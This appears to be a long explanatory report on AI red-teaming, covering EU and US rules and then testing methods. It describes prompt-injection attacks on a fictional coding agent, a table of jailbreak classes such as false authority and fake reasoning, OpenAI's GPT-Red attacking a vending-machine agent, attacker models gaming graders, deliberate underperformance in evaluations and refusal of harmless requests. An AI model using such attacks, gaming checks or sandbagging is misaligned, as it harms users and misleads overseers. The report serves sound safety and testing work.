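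Article 55 doesn't specify how long a test should last or what the testers should have access to. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's Code covers much of this, but signing is voluntary. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show compliance in other ways. A company that doesn't sign still has to test its model and persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. Even for companies that sign, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

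The chapter covers models rather than the products built on them. If Mender's maker had licensed its model from another company, the duty under Article 55 would normally fall on that company. A signatory must test its model with the kinds of tools it expects customers to connect, so its tests would cover coding agents in general. But Article 55 would not require anyone to test Mender itself, even though the hidden instruction in the bug report depends on how Mender works.

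The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, the Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or have a model recalled. The Act also provides for fines. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### What Appendix 3 adds

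Appendix 3 of the chapter could be used almost as written for a mandate's sections on access and resources. It applies to the full assessment a signatory carries out before putting a model on the market, not to the short checks during training.

The first requirement concerns elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability in a test. Testers must be at least as good at this as the people likely to misuse the model in each scenario. If a criminal group could retrain Mender's model and connect it to better hacking tools, typing a few harmful requests into the product would not be an adequate test. Testers must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms during an evaluation.

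Signatories must then test their safeguards under attack, for example with jailbreaks or by retraining the model to remove its refusals. The more the decision to release a model relies on its safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be. A model that could help a great deal with a weapon needs much more proof that it refuses than one that can't help. The tests must also take into account how likely the safeguards are to weaken over time, which is sensible because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks.

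The team must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, this extends to the model's internals, such as its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and the raw scores it gives to possible next words. Access also includes any reasoning the model writes out before answering, which may show whether the model refused a dangerous request or lacked the information to answer it.

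The team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the harm. The suggested qualifications are a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience, a record of designing a respected test for the risk, or three years' work in a relevant field. Testers must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods. The computing budget must allow for long, parallel and repeated tests. Engineers must also be available to look for software bugs or refusals that make the model seem less able than it is.

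These requirements are harder to ignore because a signatory must tell the AI Office what access and resources its internal testers received. Its report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which may be enough to reveal that a test was badly designed. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too.

### Are the staffing rules too prescriptive?

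Industry objects that regulators should not specify testers' qualifications or timetables. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code and said its measures went far beyond the AI Act. His complaint was about the Code as a whole, but it applies naturally to the staffing rules. Some excellent jailbreakers have no degree or publications, and Google's red team has noted that many attacks don't require a PhD. Four weeks may also be too long for a minor update and too short for a new kind of agent.

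The requirements are looser than part of the objection assumes. The qualifications are "indicative" and equivalent experience counts, so a company could hire a brilliant teenager to attack its model as long as the rest of the team could judge whether the answers were dangerous. The 20 days are an example of adequate time rather than a fixed minimum. Signatories may also do less, including going without outside evaluators, for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one they have already assessed.

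A better version of the objection is that examples tend to become standards. A compliance department that has to prove its testing was adequate will find it much easier to point to 20 days and three PhDs than to explain why 12 days and a gifted amateur were enough. It may also stop at 20 days when the testers need 40. The rules could then produce teams that have good credentials and test for the expected number of days but aren't especially good at breaking models.

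The case for the rules is still stronger, mainly because "adequate" is almost impossible to check without an example. Time is usually the first thing a company cuts when a competitor is about to release a model, and a testing team that asks for four weeks is much more likely to get them if its managers know the regulator expects the same. Testers also need specialist knowledge, because someone with no training in chemistry could mistake confident nonsense for a working recipe, or the reverse, however skilled they were at jailbreaking. Mender's mandate therefore follows the Code's figures, but it also requires the team to report untested scenarios, so that nobody assumes 20 days was enough when it wasn't.

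### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced models, but none of the laws specifies how testers must attack a model or for how long. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed this threshold so far, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In California and Illinois, the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer's location does not matter if people in these states can use its models.

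California acted first, when Governor Newsom approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The law requires large developers to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Their other main duties are to publish reports on models, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). An analysis for the California Legislature called the approach "very light-touch" and noted its focus on transparency.

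SB 53 has some force because companies must implement the frameworks they publish. A company that promises in its framework to test every model for four weeks has to do it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*. But each company writes its own framework, and a vague one is legally safer than a detailed one. A testing team should therefore try to get its time and access written into the published framework, where managers can't quietly reduce them.

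New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. New York's law therefore changes little for a testing team already covered by California's, except that a second state can enforce similar duties.

Unlike the other two laws, Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to undergo annual audits by an independent third party, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A framework must also address risks from a company's internal use of its models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. This should give companies a reason to test models before their own staff rely on them.

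Auditors must check whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. None of these checks necessarily involves attacking the model. If a company promises "red teaming before release" in its framework, one auditor could accept a two-day exercise, while a stricter one might call it a material gap. The first few audits will probably determine which reading becomes normal. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine give the same date for the framework.

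An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly defines "deploy" to exclude giving a third party a model mainly for research or evaluation. If the signed version kept this wording, a company can give outside testers a model without first publishing the reports required before deployment.

### The White House Accord and earlier pledges

American companies had already made voluntary promises about testing. In 2023, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the first to make commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined later. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reports that the second group agreed to internal and external testing, and that companies faced no punishment if they failed to follow through.

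On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promise to monitor their models' abilities during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports.

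Under the Accord, each company will also "empower an internal team" to ensure that its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Accord goes further here than the 2023 pledges, whose promise to test did not mention fixing what the testers found.

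But checking that controls work as intended is closer to quality assurance than to adversarial testing. A team could confirm that every filter on Mender blocks what its designers intended without ever thinking to hide an instruction in a bug report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Those standards could eventually require companies to actively search for new failures, but until they do, a company can keep its promise with a team that does no adversarial testing.

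| Rule | Binding? | Adversarial testing | Disclosure | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Required | Reports on serious incidents; signatories of the Code also report on each model | Outside evaluators in most cases, for signatories | Commission can enforce it |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Left to the company's framework | Framework, model reports and incidents | No audit | In force |
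| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Left to the company | Similar to California | No audit | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Left to the company's framework | Similar to California | Annual audit | Starts January 1, 2027; audits a year later |
| White House Accord | No | Not specified | Reports to a board committee | Auditor or evaluator | Signed September 29, 2026 |

A company that operates in both Europe and the United States can save some work by writing its mandate to the standard of Appendix 3 and putting the main points in its American framework. The state laws then require it to do what it has already promised the EU.

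### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law that would replace or add to these state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that the main attempts to override them have been executive actions. A December 2025 order, for example, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In another order, from June 2026, Trump asked developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

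The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Its original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Illinois could probably keep its audits if the new version passed, but the original would have put them at serious risk.

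Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that nobody on a December 1 panel in Washington was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, said that Utah's lawmakers were considering whether to require audits and how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wanted lawmakers to define first what an audit would measure and against what standard. A detailed mandate would provide part of that definition, because an auditor can check whether four testers had 20 days, the helpful-only model and the money they were promised.

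## How do testers probe a model for weaknesses?

Testers probe a model by trying an attack, seeing what the model does, changing the attack and trying again. A person can do this by hand, or a program can do it thousands of times overnight. Either way, much of the value comes from the team's decisions before the first attempt and its checks after the first success.

### One session from start to finish

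In the first scenario in the test plan for Mender, a fictional coding agent, a stranger hides an instruction in a bug report to make Mender send out a customer's passwords. The tester first writes down the threat model. The stranger can post one bug report and knows roughly what Mender does, but can't see the customer's private files or change Mender's settings. Without these limits, the tester could succeed by using powers no stranger would have.

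Next, the tester defines success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful pattern. Each of its 41 scenarios specified a harmless task for the agent, the place where an attacker could insert text, the harmful action the attacker wanted and the criteria for success. In 32 of them, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply hid the attack from the user. For Mender, success might mean that a fake password planted by the tester arrives at an address the tester controls. With a vague definition such as "Mender behaves unsafely", the tester and the engineers would argue about every result.

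The first attempt can be crude. Suppose the tester writes the instruction openly in the bug report, and Mender fixes the bug without sending anything. The final reply won't show where the attack failed, so the tester reads the full record of Mender's actions. Mender may have skipped that part of the report or identified the instruction as an attack. It may also have tried to follow the instruction but looked for the passwords in the wrong folder, in which case the attack almost worked.

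Careful reading of a model's replies also catches successful attacks that look like failures. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that was supposed to keep a database table secret. On one user's 614th attempt, the chatbot refused the request and then listed the table's contents in the same reply.

The tester then varies the attack, preferably one feature at a time. If the tester changes the wording, the position and the supposed sender all at once and the attack works, it's unclear which change mattered. The tester logs every attempt with its exact text, the model version, the settings and the result. Logging failures as well as successes saves the next tester from repeating them.

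One success could be luck, so the tester has to reproduce it. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had worked once, and many failed the second time, even against the model they had originally worked on. Against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Mender's tester might run the attack 20 times on fresh copies of the system, then try it on another customer's project.

Last, testers grade the finding's severity, mainly by how much damage the attack does, how often it works, how much skill it takes and how many customers it could reach. An attack that steals passwords in 12 of 20 runs, takes an amateur an afternoon and works on any public project is severe, and under Mender's mandate it delays the release. An attack that works once in 200 runs and makes Mender write a rude comment doesn't justify even a day's delay. The company should agree on the scale before testing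 starts, because people waiting for a launch are likely to find reasons to call a severe finding moderate.

The damage from a jailbreak depends on how useful the model's answer is. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), graders score each answer by whether it meaningfully helps someone do harm.

### The main classes of attack

Many attacks exploit a model's difficulty in judging how much authority a piece of text has. Developers train models to give first priority to the company that made them, then to the business using them, then to the user, and last to any web page or file they read. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Attackers try to make low-ranking text look more authoritative than it is. They may also disguise a forbidden request or change the model itself.

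The table uses the homework tutor, which refuses to give finished answers.

| Class of attack | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Rewords, translates or encodes a request so the model doesn't recognise it | A pupil asks for the answers in Latin |
| Fiction | Places the request inside a story or a role | A teacher in a story reads the answers aloud |
| Escalation | Moves towards the request over several harmless steps | A pupil asks for an outline, then a paragraph, then the rest |
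| False authority | Imitates a message from someone the model should obey | A pupil pastes in a note from the "head teacher" |
| Fake reasoning | Imitates the notes a model writes while working, so it treats the attacker's conclusion as its own | The pasted text looks like the tutor's own decision to help |
| Pressure | Promises a reward or threatens a punishment | A pupil threatens to leave a bad review |
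| Prompt injection | Hides an instruction in material the model reads | A classmate hides one in a shared worksheet |
| Mechanical search | Uses a program to alter strings of characters until a refusal fails | A program tries thousands of odd endings to the same question |
| Retraining | Changes the model so it no longer refuses | Someone copies the tutor's model and trains away its refusals |

An attacker can combine several of these, for example by hiding fake reasoning in a worksheet. OpenAI uses "prompt injection" more broadly than the table does. It calls an attack "indirect" if the instruction is in outside material, and "direct" if a user's own message tries to override instructions from the developer.

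Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in their data into 27 strategies. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate (4.3%), followed by telling the model to suppress its doubts (4.1%) and offering rewards or punishments (4.0%). These differences are too small to support a firm ranking, especially since some participants used one favourite strategy repeatedly. More worryingly, a single template that presented the whole exchange as a simulation worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes.

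### Why agents give attackers more to work with

The person attacking a chatbot is usually its user. An agent also reads material from people who never speak to it, and any of them could be an attacker. Mender reads bug reports, comments in code, instructions that come with downloaded software and the output of the programs it runs. If it reads 40 such items during one job, an attacker needs to control only one of them.

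Agents can also do more damage, because they act on what they read. Nikhil Kandpal, one of GPT-Red's creators, said in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that "the risk surface grows and the blast radius also grows." Attacks can also come through images. Wallace and colleagues show a coffee receipt, generated by their attacking model, with a web address for stolen data printed on it as if it belonged there.

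Users may not notice an attack. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A hidden instruction in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline without suspecting an attack.

All 13 models in the study failed at least some of the time, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so real-world attackers would probably succeed less often. But the study's attackers had only one turn, so they couldn't build up to a request gradually.

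What testers learn also depends on which model they attack. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A team with several models should develop some of its attacks against the most robust one, because even hundreds of successes against weaker models could reveal nothing about its best defences.

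### The first automated attackers

Early red teaming of language models depended on people. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers try to talk models into harmful answers. The same year, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used a language model instead. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it wrote questions, a second model answered them, and an automated scorer picked out the harmful answers. The model-written questions were at least as good as human-written ones at drawing out offensive replies.

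Developers can improve such an attacker with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model's good attempts so that it makes similar ones more often. But if the attacker is rewarded only for success, its attacks tend to become less varied. Suppose the story trick works on the tutor 30% of the time, while false authority works 5% of the time but would reach 60% with practice. Stories earn the attacker more reward at first, so it increasingly relies on them and never practices false authority enough to improve. The team ends up with 10,000 stories, fixes the story problem and wrongly believes the tutor is safe.

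In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tried two ways of making an automated attacker's attempts more varied. They had a language model propose many different goals for the attacker, and they rewarded attacks for being unlike earlier ones as well as for succeeding. The approach needs some care, because the attacker can also earn the reward for novelty with attacks that don't work.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

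GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on July 15, 2026, is a language model that attacks other models. OpenAI uses it only internally. The company trained it from GPT-5.5 with roughly as much compute as it had used for the reinforcement learning of recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

GPT-Red trained through self-play, competing against a group of defending models that trained at the same time. In each round, the system gave a defender a task, such as researching a question online. It also gave GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send out private data, and a place to insert text. GPT-Red drafted an attack, tried it on the defender, read the result and revised it, much as a human tester would. It then submitted a final version, which the defender encountered partway through its task.

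GPT-Red earned a reward only if its attack followed the rules and achieved its goal. The defenders earned a reward only if they both resisted the attack and completed their original task. If resisting had been enough, they could have earned the reward by refusing to read anything, which would have kept them safe from attacks but made them useless.

Each environment had a fixed threat model. GPT-Red could change a single tool result, such as one web page or email, or a few unprotected files, but not the user's standing instructions. It usually saw the user's latest message and the text it would alter, and it could try a limited number of attacks on the defender. Sometimes it also saw the full record of the defender's work and the probability the defender assigned to each word. Few real attackers would have that much information, and an equally skilled attacker without it would probably do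 worse.

In early trials with a single defender, this attacker also settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers then trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that one trick couldn't beat them all. In a test with nine defenders, the attacks that beat one did not always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each. This method only varies how the attacker pursues its goals, and people still have to choose the goals and the environments.

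OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its next production model. For one set of tests, the researchers ranked the attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and saved the stronger half for testing. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of the training to test whether the model's resistance would carry over to unfamiliar settings.

### What the 84% figure shows

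OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The test used an internal copy of Dziemian and colleagues' public arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

The 13% is a weak measure of what people can do. Participants in the original contest spread their efforts over 13 anonymous models, and the organisers added GPT-5.1 only for the final wave. Neither the announcement nor the paper states how many human attempts the figure represents. GPT-Red could concentrate on one target and refine its attacks before submitting them. It had also trained against OpenAI's earlier models, which probably included GPT-5.1 or a very similar model.

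GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could first try its attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. So a good part of the gap between 13% and 84% comes from letting the attacker practise on the target, which any testing team can do without training a special model.

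Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. The test does show that GPT-Red is very good at finding an attack that works once somebody has specified the target, the goal and the place to insert the text.

### The vending machine and the coding agent

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an Andon Labs AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red then attacked the live agent and achieved all three by faking information so that its message appeared to come from a trusted administrator.

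This is better evidence of real danger than a score in a simulated arena, because the target was a working system that OpenAI hadn't built for the test. But the evidence comes from only one agent, and the simulation closely matched the real system. An outsider without such a simulation would have had to practise on the live machine, where the staff might have noticed the 50-cent items.

In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent in ten data theft scenarios, with three runs per attacker. They did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate the difference precisely, but both attackers used the same tools, so the result suggests that GPT-Red's training added something beyond the chance to practise.

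### How robust is GPT-5.6?

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Other tests of GPT-5.6 produced very different failure rates.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Human-written attacks from the public arena, rerun | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, in a copy of the arena | Below 4% |
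| Known attacks in search results and the output of other tools | 9% |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar settings kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

Part of the difference comes from what each test counts. The 0.05% is a share of all attempts, including the failed ones GPT-Red made while looking for an attack that worked. The tests in the bottom row include attacks that researchers selected because they had already succeeded often against another model. Wallace and colleagues add that ambiguous cases and grading errors keep any model from scoring perfectly on some of the tests.

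The 0.05% also can't be compared with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one successful attack. An attacker that fails 999 times in a scenario and then succeeds has a success rate of 0.1% per attempt but 100% per scenario. Comparing the two figures would greatly overstate how much OpenAI's models had improved.

OpenAI built the attacker, GPT-Red, trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks and then graded how well GPT-5.6 resisted them. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist attacks in general, or only those in GPT-Red's style. A low failure rate against GPT-Red therefore doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would cope with an attacker that works differently.

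Some of the evidence suggests that GPT-5.6 has learned to resist more than GPT-Red's style of attack. It resisted all the human-written attacks from the arena and improved on Tensor Trust, an outside collection of attacks written by people. But these attacks were fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues' work on 12 published defences showed how badly a defence can do once attackers adapt to it. A stronger test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, preferably with a team that had no part in building GPT-Red. OpenAI expects future versions of GPT-Red to be stronger, which is a good reason to treat the 0.05% result as temporary.

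The improvement also didn't extend to jailbreaks, where GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 in the system card's tests. OpenAI calls these results directional rather than definitive, and it tested the model without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Still, GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, so its success with injections isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 is harder to misuse.

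### When the grader is wrong

All these figures depend on graders, which are the programs, models or people that classify each attack as a success or failure. A small grading error hardly matters if half the attacks succeed, but it can ruin the measurement when successful attacks are rare.

Suppose 50 of 100,000 attacks succeed, a rate of 0.05%. A grader catches all 50 but also counts 1% of the failures as successes, which adds about 1,000 false ones. The reported rate is then 1.05%, about 21 times the true rate, and 95% of the reported successes are false. The team can correct this by reading the roughly 1,050 reported successes, which is tedious but possible.

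The opposite error, missing real successes, is harder to find. If the grader misses half of them, the reported rate is 0.025%, which doesn't look wrong. A random sample of the attempts marked as failures would have to be enormous to include even a few of the 25 missed successes. Testers can get a better check by mixing known successes into the attempts being graded and counting how many the grader catches.

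Reinforcement learning makes grading errors worse, because an attacker gets the same reward for fooling the grader as for beating the defender. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, a defender was instructed not to use emojis or other symbols. The attacker prompted it to reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. The attacker was rewarded without finding a real weakness, and the researchers report that their attackers often used such tricks. In August 2026, OpenAI added a note to the system card about updated tests with clearer grading that is harder to exploit.

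Researchers can close some of these loopholes in advance. In jailbreak training, OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to translate it, since the attacker would learn nothing new. Dziemian and colleagues remove the attacker's text before a language model judges the agent's reply, which also stops the attacker from instructing the judge to give full marks.

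### What people find and programs miss

Mulla and colleagues compared automated and manual attacks by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, many of which involved making a chatbot reveal a secret. Automated attacks succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%, counting each user's work on each challenge as one case. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that built and runs the platform hosting the challenges, so they have a commercial interest in how people view AI red teaming.

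The comparison's design is a bigger problem than the study's sponsor. Users chose their own methods, and those who wrote a program may have been more skilled or more determined. The researchers also identified automation partly by volume, labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones, so the study largely compares people who kept going with people who gave up.

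The automated group included cases that mixed both methods. These made up more than half of the group, and a person may have had the crucial idea in them. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the choice of which challenges to automate doesn't fully explain the gap. But on several of them, only a handful of users tried automation. Most of the targets were also old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the percentages are weak evidence about models in 2026.

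The individual sessions are more useful than the averages. The user who got the secret table on the 614th attempt used a program that tried hundreds of small variations, which few people would have had the patience to do by hand. Another user, working by hand, got a different chatbot's secret in 12 attempts by turning the request into a guessing game.

GPT-Red has the same strength as the program but is much more skilled. Dylan Hunn, another of its creators, told MIT Technology Review that it was extremely persistent in finding the most effective version of an attack. It has also come up with new kinds of attack, although others found its best-known one, fake reasoning, as well. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest used the same strategy thousands of times, and a separate group of researchers described it at about the same time.

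SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited at image-based attacks, so OpenAI will keep using human testers for both. A team that relied on GPT-Red alone could miss a fairly ordinary threat, such as a misuser who talks to a model for an hour and asks for a little more each time.

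People also notice possibilities that nobody has written into the test. GPT-Red searches for attacks in the place its environment allows, such as the text of a bug report. A person who knows how programmers work might realise that Mender also reads file names, which nobody had listed as a possible point of attack. Experts can also spot a harmless-looking answer that contains the one detail a criminal was missing, which an automated grader could easily overlook.

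The two approaches therefore work best in sequence. When Microsoft tested Bing Chat, the examples its staff found by hand became the starting points for much larger sets of test cases. Mender's team could spend its ten days on the hidden instruction the same way. People would look for new routes during the day, and a program would try thousands of variations on each one overnight. In the morning, the testers would check the successes and group them by cause.

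## How do testers measure what a misuser could do with a model?

To measure what a misuser could do with a model, testers need separate tests for what the model can do and what its safeguards let through.

A model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards can improve together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, "a significant step up in cyber capabilities". In tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Testers could not tell from the refusal rate alone how much a misuser would gain from the 8.5% of prohibited requests that Astra did not refuse.

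Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, covers a helpful-only version of the Muse Spark model, the model itself, and Meta AI, the product built on it. Meta judged that the model was likely "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and "moderate or lower risk" with them. If someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards, the higher level applies again.

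Testers also need to count the harmless requests that safeguards block. Muse Spark refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity requests, and the default version of Meta AI refused 30.3%.

### How refusals hide ability

Refusals make a model look less able than it is. OpenAI provided an unusually clear example in October 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives both models' results on a test of knowledge about biological risks.

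| Model | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |

OpenAI had not trained GPT-Rosalind-6 on any additional data, so the 15-point gap reflects how readily each model answers rather than a difference in knowledge. A team that tested only Astra would have underestimated what a misuser could get from it with a successful jailbreak.

How testers count refusals can also determine which side of a threshold a model falls on. OpenAI treats 80% on this test as a sign of high capability. GPT-Rosalind-6 falls just short if refusals earn no credit, but scores 85.0% if every refusal counts as correct. The higher score probably overstates the model's ability, since the model would have got some of those questions wrong. Overestimating is the safer error when testing for weapons risks, but using a helpful-only model removes most of the guesswork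 because it attempts the questions.

Helpful-only testing is useful for assessing other harms too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

### What weak elicitation misses

A model that refuses nothing can still do badly in a test if elicitation is weak, meaning that the testers haven't used tools, prompting, computing time or further training to bring out its full ability. Under the European Commission's Code, testers must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the likely misusers.

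Suppose Mender's team gives the helpful-only model a practice network to break into, and it fails ten times out of ten. The testers read the records and notice that one of the model's tools returns so much text that the model loses track of its plan. An engineer shortens the tool's output in an afternoon, and the model then breaks in four times out of ten. If the team had stopped after the first result, it would have reported that Mender couldn't help a criminal group, even though a group with one competent engineer could have made the same fix.

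A successful test proves that a model can do something, but a failed one shows only that the testers couldn't get it to. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, had up to 24 hours for each task in a test of machine-learning engineering, but it stopped after an average of 3.95 hours and earned a medal in only 15.8% of attempts. Meta interprets this as a sign of limited ability, which may be right, but a determined misuser would look for a way to keep the model working. Meta acknowledges that different supporting software or more computing power could change the model's scores.

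Testers also have to use the same elicitation for each model when they compare models. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected one of GPT-6 Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search in the test and the comparison models had not.

A team can try several kinds of extra effort to raise a model's score, stop when none of them works, and list what it tried, but it can't prove that it has reached the model's limit.

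### Testing by harmful fine-tuning

Some misusers can retrain a model as well as prompt it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. Once someone has downloaded a copy, OpenAI can't take it back or stop them from using it by banning an account.

Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of the two models. They trained it to stop refusing requests, and then to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Their imagined attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. The researchers all worked for OpenAI and used its best training methods. They did not release the retrained models.

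The released version scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer them. After the harmful training, it scored higher than human experts. The training had less effect on other tests. The model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and taking its most common answer from many attempts at each question did not improve its results further.

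The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with two kinds of model. One was a helpful-only version of o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" capability level. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, but did worse on the others and in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

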